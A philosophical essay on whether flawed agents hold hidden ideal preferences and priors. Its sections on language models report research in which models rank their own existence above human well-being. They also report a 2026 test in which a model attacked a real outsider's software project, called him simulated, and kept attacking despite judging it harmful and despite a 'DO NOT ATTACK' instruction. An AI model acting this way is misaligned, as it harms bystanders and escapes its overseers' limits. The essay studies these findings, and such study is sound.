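In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz argues that it is very hard to work out what to call an agent's states. Her example is a restaurant menu with two dishes, Xi'an noodles and eggplant. You are almost indifferent between them, but the eggplant sounds slightly better. Then you notice a third dish, Lanzhou noodles, which you have always liked less than Xi'an noodles, and you start leaning towards the Xi'an noodles.

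Psychologists have documented many reversals of this kind. They look irrational because a dish you won't order shouldn't change your preference between the other two. Decision theorists call this rule the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Andrew Howes and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people who make such choices have consistent preferences but can't see them clearly. For example, suppose you know that the eggplant is worth 5.5 to you, but you think the Xi'an noodles are equally likely to be worth 2, 5 or 8. Their average value is 5, so you choose the eggplant. You are just as unsure about the Lanzhou noodles, but when you compare the two noodle dishes, you can tell that you like the Xi'an noodles more. The Xi'an noodles therefore can't be worth 2, the lowest possible value. They are also twice as likely to be worth 8 as 5, because 8 is higher than two of the three possible values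 of the Lanzhou noodles, while 5 is higher than only one. Your estimate for the Xi'an noodles rises to (5 + 8 + 8)/3 = 7, so you order them.

The third dish is a clue to what you already wanted. If the Xi'an noodles are worth 8 to you, you preferred them all along, and you would have ordered the wrong dish from the shorter menu. Howes and colleagues' full model is noisier but has the same structure. You have consistent preferences, but the part of you that chooses cannot observe them directly and gets only partial information about them. They conclude that people who behave in this way are, on average, rational.

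Thomas Icard, also writing in 2016, suggested a different way to think about glimpses like these. He identified a person's credences with their disposition to *sample*, meaning to come up with possibilities at random, some more often than others. Sampling doesn't require a stored list of how likely each possibility is. In a Galton box, for example, balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up at the bottom in a bell curve, but nothing in the box represents that curve.

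Aronowitz applies Icard's idea to preferences and adjusts both theories until they predict the same choices from the same menu by the same calculation. The only remaining difference is that the first theory identifies your preferences with the hidden values, while the second identifies them with your tendency to come up with one ranking or another, which varies with the menu.

| | Hidden preferences (from Howes) | Dispositions to sample (from Icard) |
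|---|---|---|
| Are your preferences consistent across menus? | Yes | No, or the question doesn't apply |
| Do you choose as well as anyone could with the information you can reach? | Yes | No |
| Do your choices always reflect your preferences? | No | Yes |

An ideal agent would get a yes in every row. On the first theory, you are like the economists' rational agent inside a psychological shell, and it can be true that you want the noodles even though you order the eggplant. On the second theory, you have no better preference that you are failing to act on.

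### Three ways to choose between them

Aronowitz argues that we can't choose between theories of your inner workings by asking which makes you more like an ideal agent, because an ideal agent has no inner workings to compare with yours. Arguments for the ideal concern what an agent does or could do. For example, someone whose credences don't add up can be sold bets that guarantee a loss, however her brain stores those credences. Counting how many of the three standards each theory says you meet doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has a principled way to weigh consistent preferences against choices that reflect them. Even if someone did, closeness to the ideal would be a poor reason to accept a theory. Psychologists build such models to find out how rational people are, and they would prejudge the answer if they favoured whichever model describes people as more rational.

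Neural data look more promising, and Aronowitz grants that such data could count against the second theory. If a brain turned out to contain a tidy ranking of dishes, it would be needlessly complicated to describe the person's preferences as dispositions. But failing to find a tidy ranking wouldn't count against the first theory, which includes no claim about how the brain stores preferences. Decision theorists write utilities as lists of numbers for convenience and don't expect to find such lists in the brain. A scan couldn't decide between the theories until we knew what a brain must contain to represent a preference, and decision theory includes no account of that.

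The third possibility is to choose the simpler theory, which works in extreme cases. If someone chose almost at random, the first theory would need a huge hidden store of preferences that hardly affected their choices. If someone chose with almost perfect consistency, the second theory would need an enormous number of samples to produce what a fixed ranking would explain simply. Most people are between these extremes, and psychologists disagree about where.

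Aronowitz hopes that some way of choosing will turn up. She suspects it will involve new standards specifically for imperfect agents, perhaps about efficiency or how an agent learns.

Evans's test helps more than this discussion suggests, because a brain could carry out the calculation that the two theories share in either of two ways. It might store a ranking and use a separate process to consult it. An injury could then damage the process but leave the ranking intact, so that you ordered erratically but still enjoyed the Xi'an noodles most, missed them when you were abroad and recommended them to friends. Or the brain might work like the Galton box, where you can't damage one part and leave the other intact, because bending the pegs changes both where the balls fall and the curve they form. We could look for evidence of which causal structure the brain has.

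Aronowitz could accept this and still ask why we should call the stored ranking your preferences rather than one influence on them. This is Wright's question again, and Evans's remarks about the rat suggest an answer. The ranking does most of what we expect of a preference if it shapes what you enjoy, miss and recommend as well as what you order, but the name seems arbitrary if it only nudges your choice in restaurants. This answer relies on a view about what preferences are for, so Aronowitz is right that brain data alone don't decide the matter. But many people would accept that view, and with it, evidence from learning and injury could settle some cases.

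The choice matters for credences too. Suppose a doctor's estimates of how common the disease is vary from day to day. She may have a correct figure that she accesses imperfectly, or only a disposition to give different estimates. If the estimates average 1%, the first description is attractive. But the doctor from the specialist hospital gives figures around 29% every time. Random noise can't explain this, because it averages out over many estimates. To say that she has a hidden prior of 1%, we would have to add a barrier that raises every estimate by about the same amount, and her years among unusually sick patients already explain her estimates without one.

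It is even less plausible that an agent has hidden credences about everything it might ever consider. Aronowitz discusses models in which people think up new theories by sampling from the space of all possible theories. She finds it much more natural to treat that space as implicit in how people search than as something they store. An ideal prior over all possible hypotheses would be at least as large, so the case for thinking that anyone stores one is weak.

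### Facts that a language model stores but doesn't produce

Injuries to human brains are rarely as neat as these examples. Researchers have much better access to *language models* than to brains. These are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers can read every number such a program computes, change any of them, and rerun the program from the same point as often as they like.

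Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models store facts that they fail to produce. They gave three small models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and collected about 1,000 answers from each model to each question. If the correct answer never came up, they added it. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

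They then compared different ways of scoring the answers. Two scores measured how likely the model was to produce each answer, and another measured how likely it was to respond "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The last score came from a *probe*, a simple statistical formula that uses some of the model's internal numbers to estimate whether an answer is correct. They trained the probe on other questions so that it couldn't learn these answers itself.

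One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. In the published example, two of the six answers were correct and four were not, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking answers by the model's likelihood of producing them put the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs. Ranking them by its "True" responses did so in five, and ranking them with the probe did so in all eight.

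Averaged across the three models, the probe's score for knowledge was 40% higher than the best score based on the models' outputs. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma model and 14% for Meta's Llama. For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

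These results show that the models contain information they don't put into their answers. It is less clear whether they *know* the facts in question. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it only a 46.5% chance of being correct, so the top-ranked answer can still be quite doubtful. The researchers also added the probe themselves. It shows that a suitable reader could extract the information, but a doctor can similarly read a patient's temperature from the colour of a strip on his forehead, even though the strip doesn't know anything. To pass Evans's test, a single state would have to explain several of the model's own successes, and damaging that state would have to make the model lose them together. Gekhman and colleagues' comparison doesn't test the effect of such damage, because it relies only on reading the models' states.

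The "True" responses are better evidence of knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. If a model can reliably recognise the right answer but almost never produces it, it already uses the information for one task but not for another. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue. It also resembles the doctor who teaches the correct figure but ignores it when prescribing. For all three models, the "True" responses gave the best of the scores based on outputs.

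Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out related facts. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France should presumably also know that Paris is in France. Davidson would also have wanted such a background of true beliefs.

### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Values are harder to find in a program than facts are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them in the choices of 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed the models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, they asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

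They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average, in the shape of a bell curve. If outcome *x* has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), and likewise for *y*, the chance that the model chooses *x* is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-shaped variable falls below z. For example, if *x* is better by 1 on average and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time. The closer the best-fitting utilities come to reproducing a model's choices, the more coherent Mazeika and colleagues take its preferences to be.

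Larger models were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Coin tosses would produce cycles 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and don't just repeat opinions from their training data.

Forced choices are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. A single answer could not show that a model was indifferent between the parrot and the property rights. The model's answers could also be consistent because it has learned a consistent picture of what people tend to say they prefer, just as a good actor can answer a long questionnaire in character. And because the outcomes were only described, the answers don't show whether the model would act to bring them about, as a person who wants a parrot usually will if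 she gets the chance.

An interpretationist would take these doubts seriously without looking inside the model first, because answers to 500 hypothetical questions are only a small part of the behaviour that an interpretation has to make sense of. The case for attributing the preferences to the model would be much stronger if it also steered conversations, plans and purchases towards the outcomes it ranked highly. If the rankings made no difference to its other behaviour, it would be better to say that the model has a stable pattern of answers to questionnaires. Williams would add a condition on how the machine produces its behaviour, to exclude anything that works like Blockhead's table.

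When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its utilities matched those of a citizens' assembly, its political bias also fell in situations that the training had not covered, much as a speaker who has learned a new word understands it in sentences she has never heard. This result is closer to what Evans was looking for, because it suggests that many of the model's choices have a common cause. As Wright might point out, though, it doesn't establish whether we should call that cause a value.

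Mazeika and colleagues inferred the models' utilities from their choices, so by construction the utilities match what the choices express. The study therefore doesn't show that a model has good values it fails to act on. The utilities were coherent but far from ideal, and in some cases a model ranked its own existence above human well-being.

### Calling an attack harmful, and attacking

The clearest recent case of a machine whose answers were better than its actions came from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of how well AI models could break into computer systems. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It described him as a simulated character. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

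Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation offline. During a long task, a model like this works from a written summary of what it has done so far. They added to that summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and go beyond its instructions.

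After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered yes to both. But when the researchers let it continue, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

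Mythos 5 may have known better, in which case its belief was correct and it either cared too little about the harm or failed to use what it knew. There are at least two other explanations. One is that the model formed the judgement only when someone asked for it. Until then, it would have been like a respondent who is committed to the right answer but hasn't yet worked it out.

The other is that it believed something false while it was working. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of *motivated reasoning*, in which the model favoured conclusions that allowed it to carry on. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that he was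 simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other model the researchers tested, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

Anthropic drew a similar distinction when it analyzed other incidents involving its models. It found both biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. These faults correspond roughly to the doctor with a biased prior and the doctor who cares little about healthy patients, and a single agent can have both.

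The models also write out some of their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers a partial view of how they reach a decision. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included an explicit thought about harm to real people or systems, often followed by a statement that the target was simulated. In the other runs, the model didn't mention such harm. It may have had the right judgement without using it, as Aristotle's sleeper has knowledge, but nothing it wrote shows that it did.

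Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. In a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, while a later Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did. Opus 5.5 was also much more likely to suspect that its conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had better values or was better at recognising tests.

Their evidence consists of what the models did, answered and wrote in their reasoning, and they warn that the answers and reasoning may not be accurate. To find out whether Mythos 5 had the judgement that its attack would harm a real person, researchers could look for the internal state that produces this answer when the model is asked, and check whether it is already there during an attack, before anyone asks. They could then alter that state. If this changed the model's answers, its warnings to other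 users and its assessments of similar plans, but not the attack, the case would be like the doctor's stroke. If the state appeared only after someone asked the question, the model would not have had the judgement when it attacked.

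## Whether there is one ideal to attribute

Suppose researchers found the state in a doctor's brain that works as her prior for a disease, and it represented a probability of 1%. To say that she has the *ideal* prior, they would also have to know that an ideal agent's prior would be 1%. They can check the medical records, but an ideal agent would get its figure by updating on those records, starting from earlier credences. If those earlier credences could reasonably have been different, there may be no single ideal prior. Ideal final values are even harder to establish, because there are no records to check them against.

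### One rational response or several

*Uniqueness* is the view that for any body of evidence there is exactly one fully rational set of credences. *Permissivism* is the view that there is sometimes more than one. Greco and Hedden, in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, explain that the two sides are arguing about reasonableness. If rationality were only coherence, uniqueness would be obviously false, since two people with the same evidence can disagree without either contradicting herself. Some permissivists take a middle position. According to Dogramaci and Horowitz's *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support* (2016), critics such as Thomas Kelly think defenders of uniqueness have shown at most that each person has only one rational option, which may differ from someone else's.

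Permissivists often start from ordinary disagreements, such as the one among palaeontologists about what killed the dinosaurs, where it seems harsh to call anyone unreasonable. Greco and Hedden reply that the palaeontologists probably don't share all their background knowledge, and that someone can reason as well as most of us and still fall short of the ideal. Permissivists also point out that simplicity and explanatory power both count in favour of a hypothesis, and nobody knows a correct way to weigh them against each other. A defender of uniqueness can answer that one weighting is correct but it is indeterminate which, or that the ideal agent has a range of credences, say from 20% to 40%, rather than an exact one.

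Greco and Hedden's own argument starts from the idea that we call people's beliefs rational partly to mark whose opinions we should adopt. Suppose two experts have the same evidence, but one has 20% credence in a claim and the other has 40%. If you have no evidence that they lack, and you judge both credences rational, you are committed to adopting both, which is impossible. A permissivist could reply that the experts should meet in the middle once they learn of their disagreement, but would then be conceding that people who share *all* their evidence, including each other's first opinions, have only one rational response.

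The weak point in this argument is the link between calling a belief rational and adopting it. A judge can think a colleague's dissent is reasonable and still not join it. Even if uniqueness is true, the argument doesn't show which response is rational.

### Choosing a prior as a gamble

In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2021) defends a radical permissivism. He describes his six-year-old godson watching the 2020 American presidential election, knowing that the candidates are called Joe, Donald and Jo, and almost nothing else. Pettigrew treats the boy's choice of credences as a gamble in which the prize is accuracy. If the boy is highly confident that one candidate will win, his credences will turn out either very accurate or very inaccurate. If he divides them equally, they will be moderately accurate whoever wins. Following William James, Pettigrew thinks that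 people can reasonably differ in how much they risk error for the chance of being right.

The boy can't maximise expected accuracy, because he has no probabilities yet. Pettigrew argues that he should instead assign weights to the best, middle and worst cases, and choose the credences with the highest weighted accuracy. A cautious child who uses weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 should have a credence of 1/3 in each candidate. An adventurous child who uses 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 should have those same numbers as his credences, in any order, so he has six priors to choose from.

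Pettigrew proves that for every coherent prior, some set of weights permits it, so if every attitude to risk were rational, every coherent prior would be too. He suspects that some attitudes are too extreme to be rational. For example, someone who starts out 99.9999% sure that one candidate will win would need weights that also make her prefer a gamble that yields a million if that candidate wins, and nothing otherwise, to a guaranteed 999,998. But he knows of no argument that shows where to draw the line.

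A defender of uniqueness can object that the adventurous child has no reason to favour Jo over Donald. The child's willingness to gamble may explain the preference, but it isn't evidence about who will win. Pettigrew's argument will therefore persuade mainly those who already think that credences are a means to accuracy and that rational people can take risks in pursuing it.

### Different priors and the same data

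How much this matters depends on how much evidence the agents get. Suppose two doctors join a clinic that has no records of a certain disease. One thinks every frequency from 0% to 100% equally likely. The other expects the disease to be rare and starts with the credences that the first doctor would have after seeing 98 healthy patients in a row. Both then see the same patients and update correctly. The table gives each doctor's credence that the next patient will be ill.

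| Patients seen | Number ill | Doctor with the even prior | Doctor who expects a rare disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.01% | 1.00% |

After ten patients, the difference is large enough to affect treatment. If the eleventh patient tests positive, and a positive result is ten times as likely in the ill as in the healthy, the first doctor will put the patient's chance of being ill at 67% and the second will put it at 16%. After 10,000 patients, the choice of prior hardly matters.

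Two people can both update correctly on the same evidence and end up disagreeing more. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, one polling expert gives a party a 42% chance of winning an election and another gives it 58%. After they learn who has won each party's primary, the first lowers her estimate to 33% because she thinks this party has chosen its weaker candidate, while the second raises his to 67% because he thinks it has chosen its stronger one.

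People can even start out agreeing about a claim and then disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 90%, and a fair coin is about to land. Both must give a 50% chance to the claim that either the event happens and the coin lands heads, or neither happens. If they see heads, the claim is true only if the event happens, so their credences in the claim become 10% and 90%.

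David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two agents watch the same stream of data forever, and each gives some probability to everything the other thinks possible, both are certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will converge (QuantEcon, *Merging of Opinions*). Nielsen and Stewart slightly weaken the second condition, and find that an agent must then be certain that the two will either reach consensus or polarise, but need not be certain which.

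These theorems put no limit on how long agreement takes, so real doctors may retire before they reach it. The theorems also cover only what the data could reveal. Two people could agree about everything Karl will ever see and still disagree about whether anything exists beyond his horizon.

### Simplicity depends on a language

One way to pick out a single prior is to use the simplicity prior, under which each extra binary digit needed to state a hypothesis halves its probability. But the number of digits depends on the language. Suppose that in a language with a basic word for "green", the hypothesis that all emeralds are green takes 10 digits, and the hypothesis that they are all grue takes 30. The prior odds are then 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of green. Someone whose language had a basic word for "grue", and who had to define "green" by mentioning a date, could get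 the same odds in favour of grue. Every emerald observed before that date fits both hypotheses, so until then observing emeralds would not reduce their disagreement.

Where hypotheses predict different observations, the choice of language matters less. A program that translates one language into the other has a fixed length, which limits how far the two priors can differ. In the emerald example, the odds differ by a factor of 2⁴⁰. Forty observations, each twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, would cancel that difference. But to say which prior was ideal *before* those observations, we would have to say which language was right. Armstrong and Mindermann ran into this problem when they had to exclude languages they thought unreasonable.

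Pettigrew's godson has a similar problem even if he is as cautious as possible. His credence that Joe will win will be 1/3 if he thinks of three possible winners, but 1/2 if he thinks only of Joe winning or losing. Pettigrew once argued that the boy should use the finest set of possibilities he can conceive of, but has since rejected that argument. Even if the argument were sound, a child with fewer concepts would rationally reach a different credence.

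### Judging a prior by its origin

In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, the economist Robin Hanson tries to narrow the choice by asking where priors come from. He imagines that someone put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior. If you found out, you would probably want to change it back.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, makes this idea precise. He gives each agent a *pre-prior*, which consists of the credences she might have had before she knew which priors she and everyone else would get. An agent is *pre-rational* if, for every event E,

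qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

Here pᵢ is her prior, qᵢ is her pre-prior, and p₁ to pₙ are the priors that all the agents received. In words, if she started from her pre-prior and learned which prior each agent received, she would arrive at her actual prior.

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they are pre-rational and attribute their disagreement to different priors, each must believe that her own prior would have favoured a finite universe more strongly only if a finite universe was more likely. She must also believe that the other's prior adds no information to her own. Both are hard to believe of a prior that came from ordinary genes, because the astronomers inherited their genes through the same process, which has nothing to do with the size of the universe. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough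 about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

In *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, Wei Dai tests the pre-rationality condition on an artificial intelligence whose programmer chose its prior by tossing a coin. The programmer gave the AI a credence of 0.6 that a second coin would land heads if the first landed heads, and 0.4 if the first landed tails. To be pre-rational, the AI needs a pre-prior on which the second coin's chance of heads depends on the first toss in the same way. But the AI knows that the tosses are independent, so both chances must be the same, and no pre-prior meets the condition.

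Wei Dai complains that Hanson doesn't say what the AI should do next. In the comments, Hanson suggested that it adopt whatever credence its pre-prior recommends. But an AI with a credence of 0.6 is likely to form its pre-prior on the same assumption, get 0.6 back, and conclude that it was lucky and that the other possible version of itself would have been wrong. Wei Dai's tentative solution uses the symmetry between the two versions, since each can work out that if it moved to 0.5, the other would have done the same.

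The doctor from the specialist hospital is in a better position than this AI. If she learns how her patients were referred there, she can update on that in the ordinary way, because it is evidence about how they differ from other patients.

Another commenter objected that Hanson's pre-rationality condition is too strict. In the commenter's example, Rational Riana builds an AI that assigns each lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If Superstitious Sally had received the kit instead, her AI would have assigned her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. Riana's AI seems right to think that Sally's would have been mistaken. Hanson accepted that an agent who thinks this way isn't pre-rational by his definition, and said he mainly wanted to show that sane people can't excuse their disagreements by appealing to different priors.

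In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski (2018) agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the AI in the coin example, although it breaks no law of probability. Demski compares it to a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. We could design such a robot to repair itself when it finds evidence of damage, and learning about a random gene seems to call for a similar repair. But Demski doesn't know what general rule would produce these repairs, and asks why an agent without pre-priors should accept a condition about them. Hanson replied that a complete method for becoming rational was too much to ask for at once, and that he was proposing one more constraint. Demski compared this to John Nash's work on games, which defined an equilibrium between players without explaining how they would reach one.

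Even if Hanson is right, pre-rationality doesn't guarantee an ideal prior. He allows that agents may keep a prior typical of their species, and a whole species could share a bad one. Demski reads a pre-prior as an extrapolation from what the agent believes. If so, it is a counterfactual ideal, and an agent that isn't pre-rational doesn't already have the corrected prior.

### What makes a final value correct

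Moral realists hold that some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants. If they are right, and the security of the gambler's children is worth more than a win at roulette, that is the fact she has to know and care about.

For theorists of idealised desire, such as Railton and Smith, the agent has to know what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. Relativists think that a value is correct only by some standard, such as the agent's own or her community's, so she has to know what the standard is and what follows from it. For example, a gambler who grew up among professional card players might know very well that her community admires winning.

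The difference between these views matters most when two people's ideal counterparts disagree. Suppose one gambler's counterpart would want her to put the home first, and another gambler's would want her to live dangerously. A theorist of idealised desire can say that both are right, each about her own good. A realist who thinks the home matters more has to say that the second counterpart is mistaken, and therefore that full information and faultless reasoning aren't enough to find the right values.

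No one knows whether idealised people would agree. Standard decision theory has no counterpart to Blackwell and Dubins's theorem for final values, because its agents update their credences on evidence but not their utility functions. If two gamblers differ only in what they want for its own sake, learning more facts won't bring them to agree. The best reason to expect some agreement is the one Ku mentions, that people share an evolutionary history. But agreement that came from our evolution would be little evidence about other kinds of agent. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wei Dai suggests that we would need a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect on values, one so convincing that everyone ended up agreeing with it.

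If pre-rationality applied to values as well as priors, every possible version of an agent would have the same values. Wei Dai reaches this conclusion in *Reflections on Prerationality*, which asks why pre-rationality should apply only to priors when genes and upbringing also shape an agent's values. Each version would need to have the values of a pre-agent that learned how it would turn out, and learning facts doesn't change a utility function. Wei Dai takes the conclusion to be absurd, and so a reason to doubt pre-rationality itself. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the believer changes, whereas "values are about you".

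Demski also finds it reasonable to average beliefs with someone when the difference is due to genetic chance, but not to average values. Most people would probably agree, but the advice depends on distinguishing beliefs from values, and choices may not reveal which of them differ. The doctor with the biased prior and the doctor with unusual values prescribe identically. Suppose a colleague has the correct prior and ordinary values, and only chance explains the differences. Under this advice, the first doctor should move her prior towards the colleague's, and the second should change nothing.

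### Charity and the interpreter

If there is more than one ideal, interpretationists have an additional problem, because they use an ideal to work out what an agent believes and wants in the first place. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson cite the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, who point out that what counts as charitable in the everyday sense depends on the interpreter. If three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence each interpret Karla charitably, they will interpret her differently.

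Our doctor's prescriptions illustrate this. An interpreter who knows that 1% of patients have the disease will conclude that the doctor has a biased prior, overrates the test or has unusual values. An interpreter who trained at the specialist hospital and believes the figure is 29% will conclude that the doctor has a correct prior and ordinary values and is making no mistake. We can check the records to see which interpreter is wrong about the disease. When interpreters disagree about final values, as liberals and conservatives did about the man attracted to other men, there may be nothing comparable to check.

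Lewis tried to avoid this by comparing Karl's way of learning with ours, but we still have to decide who "we" are. Williams replaces the interpreter's opinions with facts about what is reasonable. This works if those facts pick out one best interpretation. If several priors and several sets of values are equally reasonable, different interpretations of Karla may tie for best. An interpretationist then has to say either that there is no fact about which is correct, or that what Karla believes depends on who is interpreting her. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what she believes, so for them a tie means the method has failed.

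### When "she knows the ideal" is true

If there is one ideal, the claim that a flawed agent knows it is an ordinary claim about her, which is true or false except in borderline cases of knowledge. It is true of the doctor who learned the 1% figure from the records and teaches it but forgets it when she prescribes, and false of the doctor from the specialist hospital. If realists are right about values, it may also be true of a gambler who knows that the home matters more. However, Greco and Hedden suggest that there could be one rational response even if it is indeterminate which response that is. It could then also be indeterminate whether the agent knows it.

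If several ideals are permissible, "the ideal prior" does not refer to any one of them. After ten patients, the two doctors in the table have credences of 16.7% and 1.8%, and a permissivist may think both reasonable. Each doctor then has *an* ideal credence, but it is indeterminate whether either has *the* ideal one. Some claims are still definite. After 10,000 patients, both priors lead to about 1%, so a third doctor who still says 29% is wrong by either standard. Similarly, if every acceptable way of weighing the gambler's values ranks the home above a small thrill, she can know that much, even if nothing settles how she should compare the home with a life of adventure.

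The remaining possibility is that each agent has her own ideal. The claim is then informative only to the extent that this ideal can differ from her actual attitudes. On Ku's theory it can differ greatly, because the gambler's values may fall short of her own standards for what to value. She may know what those standards imply, or she may never have thought about it. But if her ideal values are simply whatever she wants now, she can't fail to hold them, and neither can a tyrant who is content with his cruelty, so saying that either of them holds the ideal values is uninformative. The gambler's friends clearly mean more than that, since they mean that she agrees with *them* about the rent.
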